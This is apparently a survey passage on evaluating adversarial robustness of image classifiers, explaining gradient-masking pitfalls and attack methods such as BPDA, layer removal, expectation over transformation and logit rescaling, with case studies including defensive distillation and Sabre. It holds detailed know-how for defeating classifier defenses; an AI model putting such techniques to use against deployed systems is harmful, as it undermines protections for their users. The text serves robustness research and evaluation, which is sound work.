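The attacker evaluates all the Jacobians at the values the real network computed on the forward pass. In code, the attacker can write the layer's output as $s(a) + [f^i(a) - s(a)]$ and treat the bracket as a constant when differentiating. The sum equals the real output, but only $s$ contributes a derivative.

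With this arrangement, an error in $s$ affects only the direction of a step. The later layers still receive their usual inputs, the loss is still that of the full defense, and the next step starts from a correct measure of the attack's progress. However, the attack needs more steps. If $s$ replaces the layer in both passes, the attacker is working on a different network, and the examples may not transfer to the defended one. Athalye and colleagues tried this in 2018 and found it completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

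*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. An ImageNet classifier with JPEG compression in front of it classified 70.3% of unaltered images correctly. When the stand-in for JPEG is the identity, using it in both passes means attacking the classifier without JPEG. Ten steps of that attack at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ reduced the full defense's accuracy to 60.8%, while ten steps with JPEG in the forward pass and the identity in the backward pass reduced it to 10.0%.

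### Thermometer encoding and five input transformations

Thermometer encoding can't use the identity, because it turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Athalye and colleagues wrote a smooth formula for it. With $l$ levels, entry $k$ of the real code is 1 if the pixel value $x$ exceeds $k/l$ and 0 otherwise. The stand-in replaces this jump with a ramp:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

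Rounding each entry up recovers the real code. (The paper prints the rounding as downward, which would give zeros almost everywhere.) The unrounded entries match the code only loosely. On a ten-level scale, the real code for a pixel value of 0.66 has six ones, where the ramp has 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06. A network trained on ones and zeros would never have received such inputs, which probably explains why using the ramp in both passes worked so poorly. When used only on the backward pass, the ramp just has to indicate whether raising the pixel value helps the attack.

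The designers had built their own attack, LS-PGA, which searches over the encoded values. A network with thermometer encoding and ordinary training kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against LS-PGA at a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon = 0.031$. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0% at that limit and to 1% at half of it. The designers claimed 80% accuracy when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA.

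The designers' own results suggested that their white-box attack was not working properly. Examples built on a separate, adversarially trained network lowered accuracy further, to 67%, although a working white-box attack should do better than a transfer attack. Adversarial training alone keeps accuracy at about 50% at the same perturbation limit, so adding thermometer encoding lowered accuracy under attack by about 20 percentage points. As with k-winners-take-all, the network had trained on examples from a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

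Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) proposed five transformations applied to an image before classification: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG compression, total variance minimization and image quilting. Total variance minimization drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly. Quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. The strongest transformation kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet in Guo, Rana and colleagues' tests, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced the results on another classifier.

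Athalye and colleagues then chose an attack for each transformation. For JPEG compression and the reduced brightness levels, replacing the transformation with the identity on the backward pass was enough. Cropping needed only averaging over random draws. Total variance minimization and quilting needed both methods, because they are random and have no usable derivative. At the smallest perturbation limit that Guo and colleagues had considered, accuracy against the strongest defense fell to 0%. The attack also produced a randomly chosen wrong label for every image, which is harder than producing just any wrong label. Athalye and colleagues allow that the defense might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't have full information about the quilting process.

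### When the identity points the wrong way

The identity works when each input pixel mainly affects the output pixel in the same place and in the same direction. A component that moves pixels or invents new detail breaks this condition. An attacker can then write a smooth formula by hand, train a network to imitate the component, or rewrite the component so that software can differentiate it. Even for JPEG, the identity is inefficient because it passes back fine detail in the gradient that compression will discard on the next forward pass.

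Räber and colleagues compared these options on learned compression, in which a neural network encodes a picture in few bits and then reconstructs it. Among the models they used, Hyperprior is designed to keep reconstructions close to the original. HiFiC is also designed for realism and fills in lost detail with plausible texture. CRDR has an adjustable realism setting. To imitate each model, the researchers trained a U-Net, a standard image-to-image network, on pairs of pictures and reconstructions, adding noise to the pictures in three out of four passes.

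The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, always measured on the full defense. The attacks ran for 10 steps, except the U-Net attack, which ran for 100.

| Compression | No attack | Compression left out of both passes | Identity backward | Own gradient | U-Net backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 60.76 | 10.01 | 5.19 (smoothed version) | 0.24 |
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 27.16 | 3.18 | 78.72 | 0.02 |
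| HiFiC | 61.53 | 56.84 | 32.19 | 6.65 | 7.98 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 57.59 | 27.24 | 9.01 | 4.98 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.14 | 33.58 | 8.60 | 12.12 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 57.36 | 50.77 | 23.92 | 26.64 |

Hyperprior looks almost perfectly robust when the attack uses Hyperprior's real gradient, but nearly defenseless when the attack uses the identity instead for the same number of steps. Räber and colleagues confirmed that the real gradient is useless to the attack by replacing it with random noise. After 400 steps, accuracy was 79.2% with the real gradient and 78.7% with noise. For HiFiC, the real gradient makes the attack stronger, reducing accuracy to 6.7%, compared with 32.2% with the identity. Hyperprior would rank first by a wide margin if an evaluator relied on real gradients, but last if the evaluator used each model's lowest accuracy.

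The U-Net column is harder to interpret because that attack had ten times as many steps. Räber and colleagues also ran longer attacks with CRDR's own gradient, on 5,000 images. For the high-realism version, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 24.4% after 10 steps to 8.9% after 100, well below the U-Net's 26.6%. At 16/255, accuracy was 13.9% after 10 steps with the exact gradient and 2.5% after 100, compared with 8.0% for the U-Net. Räber and colleagues suggested that the U-Net did better than the 10-step attack because true gradients become less useful at large limits, but the exact gradient did better when both attacks had 100 steps. For JPEG, the smoothed version reached 0.02% after 400 steps, so the U-Net's lead there may also be due to its extra steps. Their published results don't show whether the same is true for ELIC.

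They argue that realism itself, not gradient masking, makes the compression models harder to attack. After 400 steps at 4/255, CRDR's accuracy was 19.2% in its high-realism setting and 7.7% in its low one. Part of that gap existed before any attack, when accuracy was 62.0% and 46.1% respectively. At 8/255, accuracy in the high-realism setting was down to 6.5% and had fallen with every increase in the number of steps. The comparison supports a moderate advantage for realism, but it doesn't show how much of that advantage would remain under a better attack.

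A stand-in can also work better than a component's own derivative, as Athalye and colleagues had noted. In one experiment, Räber and colleagues used high-realism CRDR on the forward pass and the same model at a lower realism setting on the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 21.2%, compared with 24.3% when the settings matched. They did not repeat their experiments with different random seeds, so a gap this small could be noise. The gap was much larger for a defense that applies JPEG 50 times in a row. Accuracy was 67.9% when the attack computed gradients through all 50 rounds and 7.1% when it used only one.

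Attacks that use a learned stand-in can also fail. The U-Net attack at 8/255 had no effect on a sample of 100 images defended by a diffusion-based purifier, which rebuilds each image with a large random element. Räber and colleagues suspect that the U-Net could not capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run.

### Spiking and quantized networks

The choice of stand-in matters even more in spiking neural networks. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over several time steps and outputs 1 when the total passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Designers usually choose these networks to save energy, not to resist attacks, but the jump from 0 to 1 has no useful derivative, so an evaluator has the same problem as with a defensive component. Training already requires a smooth stand-in for the jump, and many evaluators reuse it in the attack.

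In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) tried 19 stand-ins on the same networks. Each attack took a single gradient step at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so differences in the number of steps can't explain the results. One network classified 87.4% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 85.8% when the attack used the identity, 38.8% with the stand-in used in the network's training, and 34.3% with the most effective of the 19. Counting an image as misclassified if any of the stand-ins fooled the network lowered accuracy to 27.8%, because different stand-ins succeeded on different images.

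Their results also show why evaluators can't rely on one fixed shape. One family of stand-ins gives each neuron a derivative that is largest at the threshold and falls to zero at a distance $\gamma$ on either side. On the same network, accuracy was 81.3% with $\gamma = 0.25$, 38.8% with $\gamma = 1$, and 67.6% with $\gamma = 3$. Most neurons contribute no gradient if the shape is too narrow, and if it is too wide, neurons that no small change could flip contribute as much as those close to flipping.

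The choice can even reverse a comparison between networks. Schmolli and colleagues designed a conversion method to produce more robust spiking networks. Under the combined attack, their network kept 41.1% and the baseline described above kept 27.8%. Under a stand-in that treats spiking neurons as ordinary units, their network kept 70.8% and the baseline kept 80.7%. An evaluator who used only that stand-in would have concluded that the method made the network less robust.

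Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjust the shape during the attack. Their default stand-in has the derivative

$$h(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]},$$

where $u$ is the neuron's distance from its threshold and $\alpha$ sets the sharpness. As $\alpha$ grows, the stand-in approaches the true step, but its derivative shrinks faster away from the threshold. At a distance of 0.5, the derivative is about 29% of its peak when $\alpha = 2$, and about 0.4% when $\alpha = 20$.

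To measure how much gradient is lost, they take the area under $h$ between $-|u|$ and $|u|$ and call it $G$. It runs from 0 at the threshold toward 1 far away. For a given stand-in, $G$ depends only on the product $\alpha|u|$ and is concave, meaning that it flattens as the product grows. Its average over many values of $|u|$ therefore can't exceed its value at the average distance. If the attacker wants the average loss to stay below a chosen level $A$, it is enough to set

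$$\alpha = \frac{G^{-1}(A)}{\mathbb{E}|u|}.$$

The attack keeps a running average of $|u|$ for each neuron, time step and image, and updates $\alpha$ as it goes. A neuron that stays near its threshold gets a sharp stand-in, and a neuron that stays far from it gets a flat one. The attacker searches for the value of $A$ that works best.

Wang and colleagues report substantially higher attack success across several kinds of adversarially trained spiking networks and conclude that earlier evaluations significantly overestimated robustness. Standard PGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps, even with the adaptive stand-in, so they also designed a new step-size rule.

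Lun, Feng and colleagues, in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, raise the possibility that an attacker cannot see which stand-in the designers used in training. Schmolli and colleagues' results suggest that hiding it wouldn't protect a network much, since the strongest attack on each of the three networks they tested used a different stand-in from the one used in training.

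The stand-in matters less as the rounding becomes finer. *AERIAL* (2026) examined networks that classify recordings of brain activity and store their values in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels where a spike allows two. For one network, attacks worked almost equally well whether they kept the rounding or ignored it. Direct attacks on two quantized versions left 22.57% and 22.52% accuracy, while attacks built on the full-precision network, which has no rounding, left 22.78% and 22.70%. In one of the quantized versions, the gradient pointed in almost the same direction as at full precision, with a cosine similarity of 0.998.

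Designers sometimes use the identity to check their own defense for gradient masking. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) did this for a network with soft-thresholding layers, which shrink every value toward zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero. Accuracy under attack stayed about the same, which the paper counts as evidence against masking. This evidence is weak on its own, because the derivative of soft thresholding is already 1 for every value that isn't set to zero, so the identity changes the gradient only for the values that are. Schmolli and colleagues' spiking network would also have passed this test, with 85.8%. In a more informative check, the paper compares the computed gradients with slopes estimated from small changes in the input, and finds no error that grows with the number of layers.

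### Filters designed to defeat the identity

If the identity works because $g(x)$ is close to $x$, a designer can try to build a filter that changes the input a lot but preserves its label. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) set this as an explicit goal in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, and also wanted the filter to be random and have no derivative. Their main design first applies Feature Distillation, a variant of JPEG compression, then lays a grid over the picture and randomly stretches or squeezes the cells, which displaces the pixels. The root-mean-square difference between input and output was 0.194, compared with 0.034 for total variance minimization. The classifier still labeled 95% of the test images correctly.

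Their tests used 100 ImageNet images and attacks that targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. After 50 rounds of BPDA with the identity, accuracy was below 5% with most earlier filters and around 70% with the new one. When they combined BPDA with averaging over random draws and continued to the perturbation limit, accuracy with the new filter was 58%, and the attack produced the target label for 7% of the images.

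These results show that the identity fails against this filter, but other stand-ins are possible. If the distortion moves part of a picture five pixels to the right, the identity applies that part's gradient five pixels away from where it belongs. Averaging over many draws then only averages misplaced gradients. The distortion is easy to differentiate, though. Once the program has drawn the random grid, each output pixel is a copy or a blend of particular input pixels, and the exact derivative sends the gradient back to them. Only the compression lacks a usable derivative, and attackers have had a differentiable version of JPEG since 2017. An attacker could therefore use the exact derivative for the distortion and a smooth stand-in for the compression.

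Qiu and colleagues reported a simpler attack that already undermines the claim. They left the compression out of the attack, averaged gradients over draws of the random distortion, and tested each candidate on the full defense. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 40% and the attack had produced its chosen label for 40% of the images. After 10,000 rounds, accuracy had fallen to 8% and the attack's success rate had risen to 90%. The attack stopped as soon as the defense returned the chosen label, so a few of these successes may depend on a lucky random draw.

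They call this attack "semi-brute-force" and consider it impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. However, the attack reached a 70% success rate after 207 rounds, an ordinary number for PGD. Qiu and colleagues' white-box threat model also sets no limit on computing time.

They proposed repeating the compression. With two compressions, the attack needed 538 rounds instead of 59 to succeed on half of the images. With three, it had not reached half after 10,000 rounds. But the attack's surrogate left out the compression completely, so each added compression widened the gap between the surrogate and the full defense. The increase in rounds reflects that gap and doesn't show how well the defense would withstand an attack that includes the compression. JPEG applied 50 times had also looked strong until Räber and colleagues computed the gradient through a single application.

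## Removing a component from the network under attack

Qiu and colleagues left the compression out of both the forward and the backward pass of their attack. In this method, called layer removal, the evaluator deletes a component from the attack surrogate, generates candidate images using the remaining network, and tests them on the full defense. Unlike BPDA, layer removal gives the attack no information about the component until the images are tested, so it works only if the images that fool the surrogate also fool the complete system.

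### When candidates carry over

Let $m(x')$ be the surrogate's score for the highest-scoring wrong label minus its score for the correct one, and let $M(x')$ be the same difference in the full defense. A positive value means the wrong label wins. Suppose that putting the component back changes this lead by at most $\eta$ for any permitted image. Then

$$m(x') > \eta \quad\Rightarrow\quad M(x') \ge m(x') - \eta > 0,$$

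so any candidate that fools the surrogate by more than $\eta$ also fools the full defense.

The easiest case is a component that rescales the scores without changing their order, because $M$ and $m$ then always have the same sign. Every candidate that fools the surrogate also fools the defended network, however small its lead. A filter that barely alters the picture usually has a small $\eta$, which the attacker can compensate for by continuing after the surrogate first gives a wrong label. The attack on the unrounded copy in the earlier rounding example did not do this.

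Removal fails when the component changes which inputs the network gets wrong, because $\eta$ may then be larger than any lead the attack can reach. Purifiers are meant to have this effect, correcting the labels of attacked pictures while leaving those of unaltered pictures alone. An evaluator who compares labels with and without a purifier on unaltered pictures may therefore find almost no differences and wrongly conclude that the purifier is safe to remove.

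Evaluators therefore have to compare the surrogate and the full defense on the candidates themselves. Suppose an attack fools the surrogate on 95 of 100 pictures. If 93 of those 95 candidates also fool the full defense, the surrogate was good enough. If only 12 do, the count alone doesn't show whether the component stops adversarial examples in general or only those that an attack on the surrogate finds.

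Some components can't be removed because the network can't run without them. For example, a network built for ten-level thermometer encoding expects ten times as many inputs as the picture supplies. A network may still run without one of its middle layers, but the later layers then receive inputs unlike those they had in training. Removing a component at the end causes neither problem, since no trained layer follows it.

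### How a softmax loses the gradient

Most classifiers end in a softmax, which turns the scores $z_i$, called logits, into probabilities. A temperature $T$ controls how sharply the probabilities favor the highest score:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}.$$

Ordinary classifiers use $T = 1$, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Neither the softmax nor the division by $T$ changes the order of the scores, so neither affects the label. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, work out the derivative, which simplifies to

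$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x} = \frac{F_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x} - \sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x}\right).$$

If one label has a probability close to 1, this derivative is close to zero for every label. The sum nearly cancels the first term for the most likely label, and the factor $F_i$ is close to zero for the others.

If a network has two labels and $T = 1$, and the correct label's logit is 5 higher than the wrong label's, the wrong label has a probability of 0.0067. This probability changes at a rate of about 0.0066 per unit change in the lead. If every logit is 100 times larger, the lead is 500, and the probability and its rate of change are both about $7 \times 10^{-218}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computed gradient is zero.

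Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a value of 0.0001 works as well as 1. But if the gradient rounds to zero, it has no sign, and the attack stops changing the input.

The attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax, which brings the lead back to 5, or by removing the softmax and working directly on the difference between two logits. Its derivative is 1 with respect to one logit and −1 with respect to the other, however large the logits are.

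### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues built a defense called defensive distillation that relies on the temperature. Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one, but defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size. The first trains on labeled pictures at a high temperature and then assigns probabilities to each training picture, for example 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. The second trains on those probabilities at the same temperature. The designers then deploy the second network with its temperature set back to 1.

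The attack used to test distillation changes a few pixels by a large amount. It uses gradients to rank the pixels, sets the most useful ones to an extreme value, and stops if it has not succeeded after changing 112 pixels. On MNIST, it made the network output a chosen wrong digit in 95.89% of 900 attempts without distillation, 24.67% with distillation at a training temperature of 5, and 0.45% at a temperature of 100. On CIFAR-10, distillation at a temperature of 100 reduced the success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%.

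Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. With distillation at a temperature of 100, the average size of the gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They interpreted this as evidence of a smoother network, whose output changes less when the input changes. They argued that the factor $1/T$ in the derivative makes the network less sensitive during training at a high temperature, and they expected the weights to preserve that effect after the temperature returned to 1. They said this explanation needed further formal analysis.

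The factor $1/T$ reduces the derivative only if the logits stay the same size. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that a network trained with its logits divided by $T$ learns to produce logits about $T$ times larger, which cancels the division. On MNIST, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 in an ordinary network to 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. When the temperature returns to 1, these large logits are no longer divided and they saturate the softmax, which caused the tiny gradients that Papernot and colleagues had measured.

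Carlini and Wagner modified the same attack to divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax, and made two smaller changes to how it selects pixels. The modified attack made the distilled network output the chosen digit 96.4% of the time, changing 36.4 pixels on average, less than 5% of the picture. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they adapted the attack to distilled networks. Still, the results provide no evidence that distillation made the network harder to fool.

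Removing the softmax without changing anything else would not have worked. A version of the original attack that uses logits also fails on distilled networks, even though its gradients don't vanish. It scores each pixel partly by its total effect on the logits of all the other labels. Suppose changing a pixel raises the target label's logit from 10 to 20 but also raises another label's from −40 to −20. The other label has practically no chance of being predicted either way, but its increase lowers the pixel's score, and the attack may reject the pixel. Distillation makes the logits about 100 times larger, so these irrelevant changes grow too. The softmax had given such labels almost no weight, so an attack that removes it needs a loss that also ignores them.

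Carlini and Wagner's follow-up paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), uses such a loss. For a target label $t$, the attack minimizes

$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right),$$

which compares the target only with its strongest rival. The constant $\kappa$ is the lead at which the attack stops trying to increase the target's advantage.

With this loss, the attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tested, under all three of the paper's distance measures. But the attack searches for the smallest change that works, with no fixed perturbation limit, so 100% success doesn't mean 0% robust accuracy at a stated $\varepsilon$. The size of the change is more informative. In the average case, distillation raised the $\ell_2$ distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that distillation adds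 almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, although 0.60 spread evenly over the image is only about 0.011 per pixel value.

The same paper also tested whether a higher temperature strengthens the defense. On MNIST, the older attack's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose from 1 to 100, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example found, so raising it had not moved the adversarial examples further away.

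Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also resists the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. Dividing the logits by $T$ should make the gradient usable again, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports, without explanation, that distillation still resists the attack after this change. An evaluator who restored the gradient but tried only one step would have concluded that the defense worked.

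Carlini and Wagner also fooled distilled networks without using their gradients, by building examples on an ordinary network. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks once $\kappa$ reached about 20, and from an ordinary network to a distilled one once it reached 40. Requiring a larger lead thus made up for a larger difference between the networks, as the inequality above would suggest. But a larger lead generally requires a larger change to the picture, so these transfer rates don't give robust accuracy at a fixed limit on that change either.

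The designers of defensive distillation later accepted that attackers could evade it. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they connected the failure to gradient masking and proposed a revised version.

### Sabre

Evaluators still make mistakes of this kind. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defense that transforms a picture before classifying it. The paper claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a limit at which no classifier can beat the roughly 10% accuracy of guessing. It also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack.

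Nicholas Carlini describes his exchange with Sabre's designers in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024). They said accuracy was higher under attack because Sabre removes noise from its inputs. He answered that, in that case, an "attack" that returns the picture unchanged would be stronger than the ones they had used.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found a flaw in the code used to evaluate the Sabre defense. The designers' attack used BPDA for Sabre's transformation. Carlini deleted the BPDA wrapper from one line, so the attack used the transformation's own derivative, and accuracy fell to 0%.

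The designers replied that they had released incomplete code. Their new version included a rounding step that their paper had not mentioned. According to Carlini, they said they had left it out because it was not fundamental to the method and the conference limited paper length. He objected that if the step was unnecessary, the first attack had already broken the defense, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it.

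In this version, the number of decimal places depends on the perturbation limit. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the usual limit for MNIST, the code's formula gives zero decimal places, so a value between 0 and 1 is rounded to either 0 or 1. This time the evaluation code differentiated through the rounding function when it should have used a stand-in. Carlini again edited one line, wrapping that function in BPDA, and accuracy fell below that of the baseline.

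The designers then said that the defense needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. In late May they sent Carlini new code that differed from the previous version by about 300 lines. He broke it by removing a layer. To generate candidates, he commented out one line that restricted values to a fixed set of levels, then restored it for scoring. Carlini reports in the revised paper that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 90% to 0%. The July version describes a fourth break, in which he reversed the sign of the attack's step size.

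Carlini had to treat a component differently in each of the first three breaks. In the first he kept the transformation exactly, in the second he replaced the derivative of the rounding, and in the third he removed the restriction to fixed levels. An evaluator who always used the same option would have missed some of the failures or needed a less direct attack to find them. The third result is conclusive because he turned the disabled line back on before measuring accuracy.

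### Removing the whole defense

An evaluator can also remove every defensive component and attack the base network alone. Purification researchers often call this gray-box evaluation, because the attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier. It measures how the defense performs against an attacker who doesn't know about it or doesn't try to get past it.

Removing a component, such as a purifier, from the network under attack usually makes a defense look stronger than it is. The attack searches for changes that fool the base network, without selecting for those that survive purification, and designers have usually developed the purifier to remove exactly such changes. The inflated figure for the sparse Fourier defense came from a test like this.

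*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test for the same defense. Its purifier searches near the input for an image that is more typical of the data according to a generative model, then passes it to the classifier. The purification radius limits how far the search may move in $\ell_2$ distance. A fixed random seed makes the purifier deterministic, and the attacker knows the seed in the white-box test.

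Both attacks used the full CIFAR-10 test set, $\varepsilon = 8/255$, 20 PGD steps and the same step size. The gray-box attack computed gradients through the classifier alone. The white-box attack used BPDA with the identity as the backward-pass approximation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Purification radius | No attack | Gray-box PGD | BPDA with the identity | Gap between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
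| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 | 39.71 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 | 23.38 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 | 15.09 |

The settings rank in opposite orders under the two attacks. A designer who relied on the gray-box test would choose a radius of 2, which has the highest accuracy both without an attack and under the gray-box attack. BPDA reduces accuracy at that radius to 48.17%, the lowest of the three. The gray-box results are all within 3.3 points of the accuracy without an attack, so they mostly reflect how well the system classifies ordinary pictures.

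Because the step count, perturbation limit and test pictures were the same, the gap comes from how each attack treated the purifier. However, the BPDA column doesn't prove that a radius of 3 is the most robust setting. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, an attack can move a CIFAR-10 picture by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most about 1.74, while the purifier can move it by up to 3. The further the purifier moves a picture, the less reason there is to expect the identity to approximate the purifier well, so some of the apparent gain from a larger radius may come from a worse approximation. The training may also have favored the largest radius, since Hoang and colleagues used one classifier for all three settings and trained it partly on pictures purified with a radius of 3.

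Hoang and colleagues also ran BPDA for 200 steps on 1,000 of the pictures with the largest radius, and accuracy was 67.9%, close to the 69.08% after 20 steps on the full set. This suggests that more steps of the same attack would not lower accuracy much. The comparison doesn't test the choice of stand-in, because both attacks used the identity. The accuracy against an attacker who knows the seed is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, although Hoang and colleagues describe it as a reliable lower bound. It may well be lower than the accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know the seed.

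### When removal is enough

An evaluator can remove a component instead of attacking the full defense if the component never changes the order of the scores, as with a softmax or a temperature. This doesn't weaken the attack, as long as the new loss concentrates on the labels that could get the highest score. Removal is also enough, whatever the component does, if the resulting attack brings the accuracy of the full defense close to zero. Carlini didn't need a more faithful attack on the third version of Sabre, because no attack could have lowered its accuracy further.

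Accuracy that stays high after removal is weak evidence of robustness. An evaluator should at least run an attack with the component in the forward pass before reporting a figure. The same applies when an attack ignores a detector or when a program has searched for the layers to remove.

Removing a component is still worth trying alongside a more faithful attack, because it takes little effort and can expose a masked gradient, as Räber and colleagues' results for Hyperprior show. An attack with full knowledge of a component should do at least as well as one that ignores it. When it does worse, the evaluator should suspect that the gradient through that component is masked.

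## Handling randomized components

A defense that draws random numbers at test time may give the same image different labels on different runs, whereas a distilled network always gives it the same label. With a randomized defense, the network an attacker differentiates can therefore differ from the one that later classifies the candidate image.

The evaluator has four options. The attack can take a new draw at each gradient step, as unmodified PGD does. It can fix the random seed so that every step uses the same draw. It can average the gradient over many draws at each step, which is EOT. Or the evaluator can remove the randomness from the surrogate, for instance by setting added noise to zero, and restore it for scoring.

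### What averaging computes

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT (expectation over transformation) for physical objects that had to fool a classifier from many viewpoints. A randomized defense poses the same problem, with random draws in place of viewpoints. Let $r$ be the draw, $p(r)$ its distribution and $L(x, r)$ the loss for image $x$ under that draw. The attacker wants to raise the average loss. Because $p(r)$ doesn't depend on $x$, the derivative passes inside the integral and acts only on the loss:

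$$\nabla_x \int p(r)\,L(x,r)\,dr = \int p(r)\,\nabla_x L(x,r)\,dr \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(x,r_i).$$

The attack draws $m$ values of $r$, computes an ordinary gradient for each, and averages them.

Averaging gradients over random draws does not give the gradient of the average loss if the loss jumps as $x$ changes. Suppose a defense adds noise drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 to a pixel value and then rounds it to the nearest 0.1. Averaged over the noise, the output equals the input, so the derivative of the average is 1. But for any single draw the derivative is zero wherever it exists, so averaging the derivatives over many draws also gives zero. Such a component needs a differentiable approximation on the backward pass as well as averaging, as image quilting did.

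The distribution must also stay the same when the image changes. Stochastic activation pruning breaks this condition, because the probability of dropping an output depends on its size, which depends on the image. The exact gradient then has a second term:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_x L] + \mathbb{E}[L\,\nabla_x \log p(r \mid x)].$$

Averaging ordinary gradients leaves out this term, so the result is an approximation however many draws the attack uses.

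### What averaging costs

Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If an entry has a mean of 0.1 over the draws and a standard deviation of 1, with normally distributed noise, a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging $m$ draws divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{m}$, so the sign is right with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{m})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 62% for 10 draws, 84% for 100 and 95% for about 271. Using 100 draws takes 100 times as much computation as using one.

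The attacker could instead use the same 100 gradients for 100 small steps, with one random draw per step. If the true gradient hardly changes over those steps, moves in the right direction outnumber moves in the wrong direction 76% of the time, and the two are equal in number 6% of the time. Taking many small steps therefore averages out some of the randomness.

### Pruning, resizing and padding

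The designers of stochastic activation pruning had tested it only against a single-step gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues ran an iterative attack that averaged the gradient over 10 random draws at each step. They also had to fix exploding gradients caused by division by numbers very close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at $\varepsilon = 0.015$ and 0% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$.

The original evaluation of random resizing and padding included three attacks: one on the network without its random layer, one using a single fixed combination of size and position, and one using a small set of fixed combinations. The strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on the ImageNet pictures that the network had originally classified correctly. The designers dismissed an attack over a larger set as computationally impossible. With 32 sizes and every possible position for each, there are 12,528 combinations.

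The attack on the fixed set had overfitted. It could adjust 268,203 pixel values to suit a handful of combinations reused at every step, so it could find changes that worked for those and few others, much as a network can memorize a small training set. The attack's own loss keeps rising even as it overfits, so evaluators can't detect the problem from the loss. They can detect it by scoring candidates on new draws and checking whether the attack succeeds less often on those than on its own combinations. A fixed seed is the extreme case, because the attack has only one combination to fit.

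Expectation over transformation (EOT) draws new random choices at every step, so the attack can't overfit to one particular combination. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, making the network give each image a wrong label they had chosen at random.

### Counting success when the answer varies

A randomized defense may mislabel an image on one run and label it correctly on the next. The table shows the probability that a candidate image counts as a success under each of four rules, where $q$ is the probability that the full defense mislabels it on any one run. The majority row assumes there are only two labels.

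| A success means | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one new run | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong on all of ten runs | 0% | 0.1% | 35% |
| Wrong on at least one of ten runs | 65% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Wrong in a majority of 101 runs | 0% | 50% | 100% |

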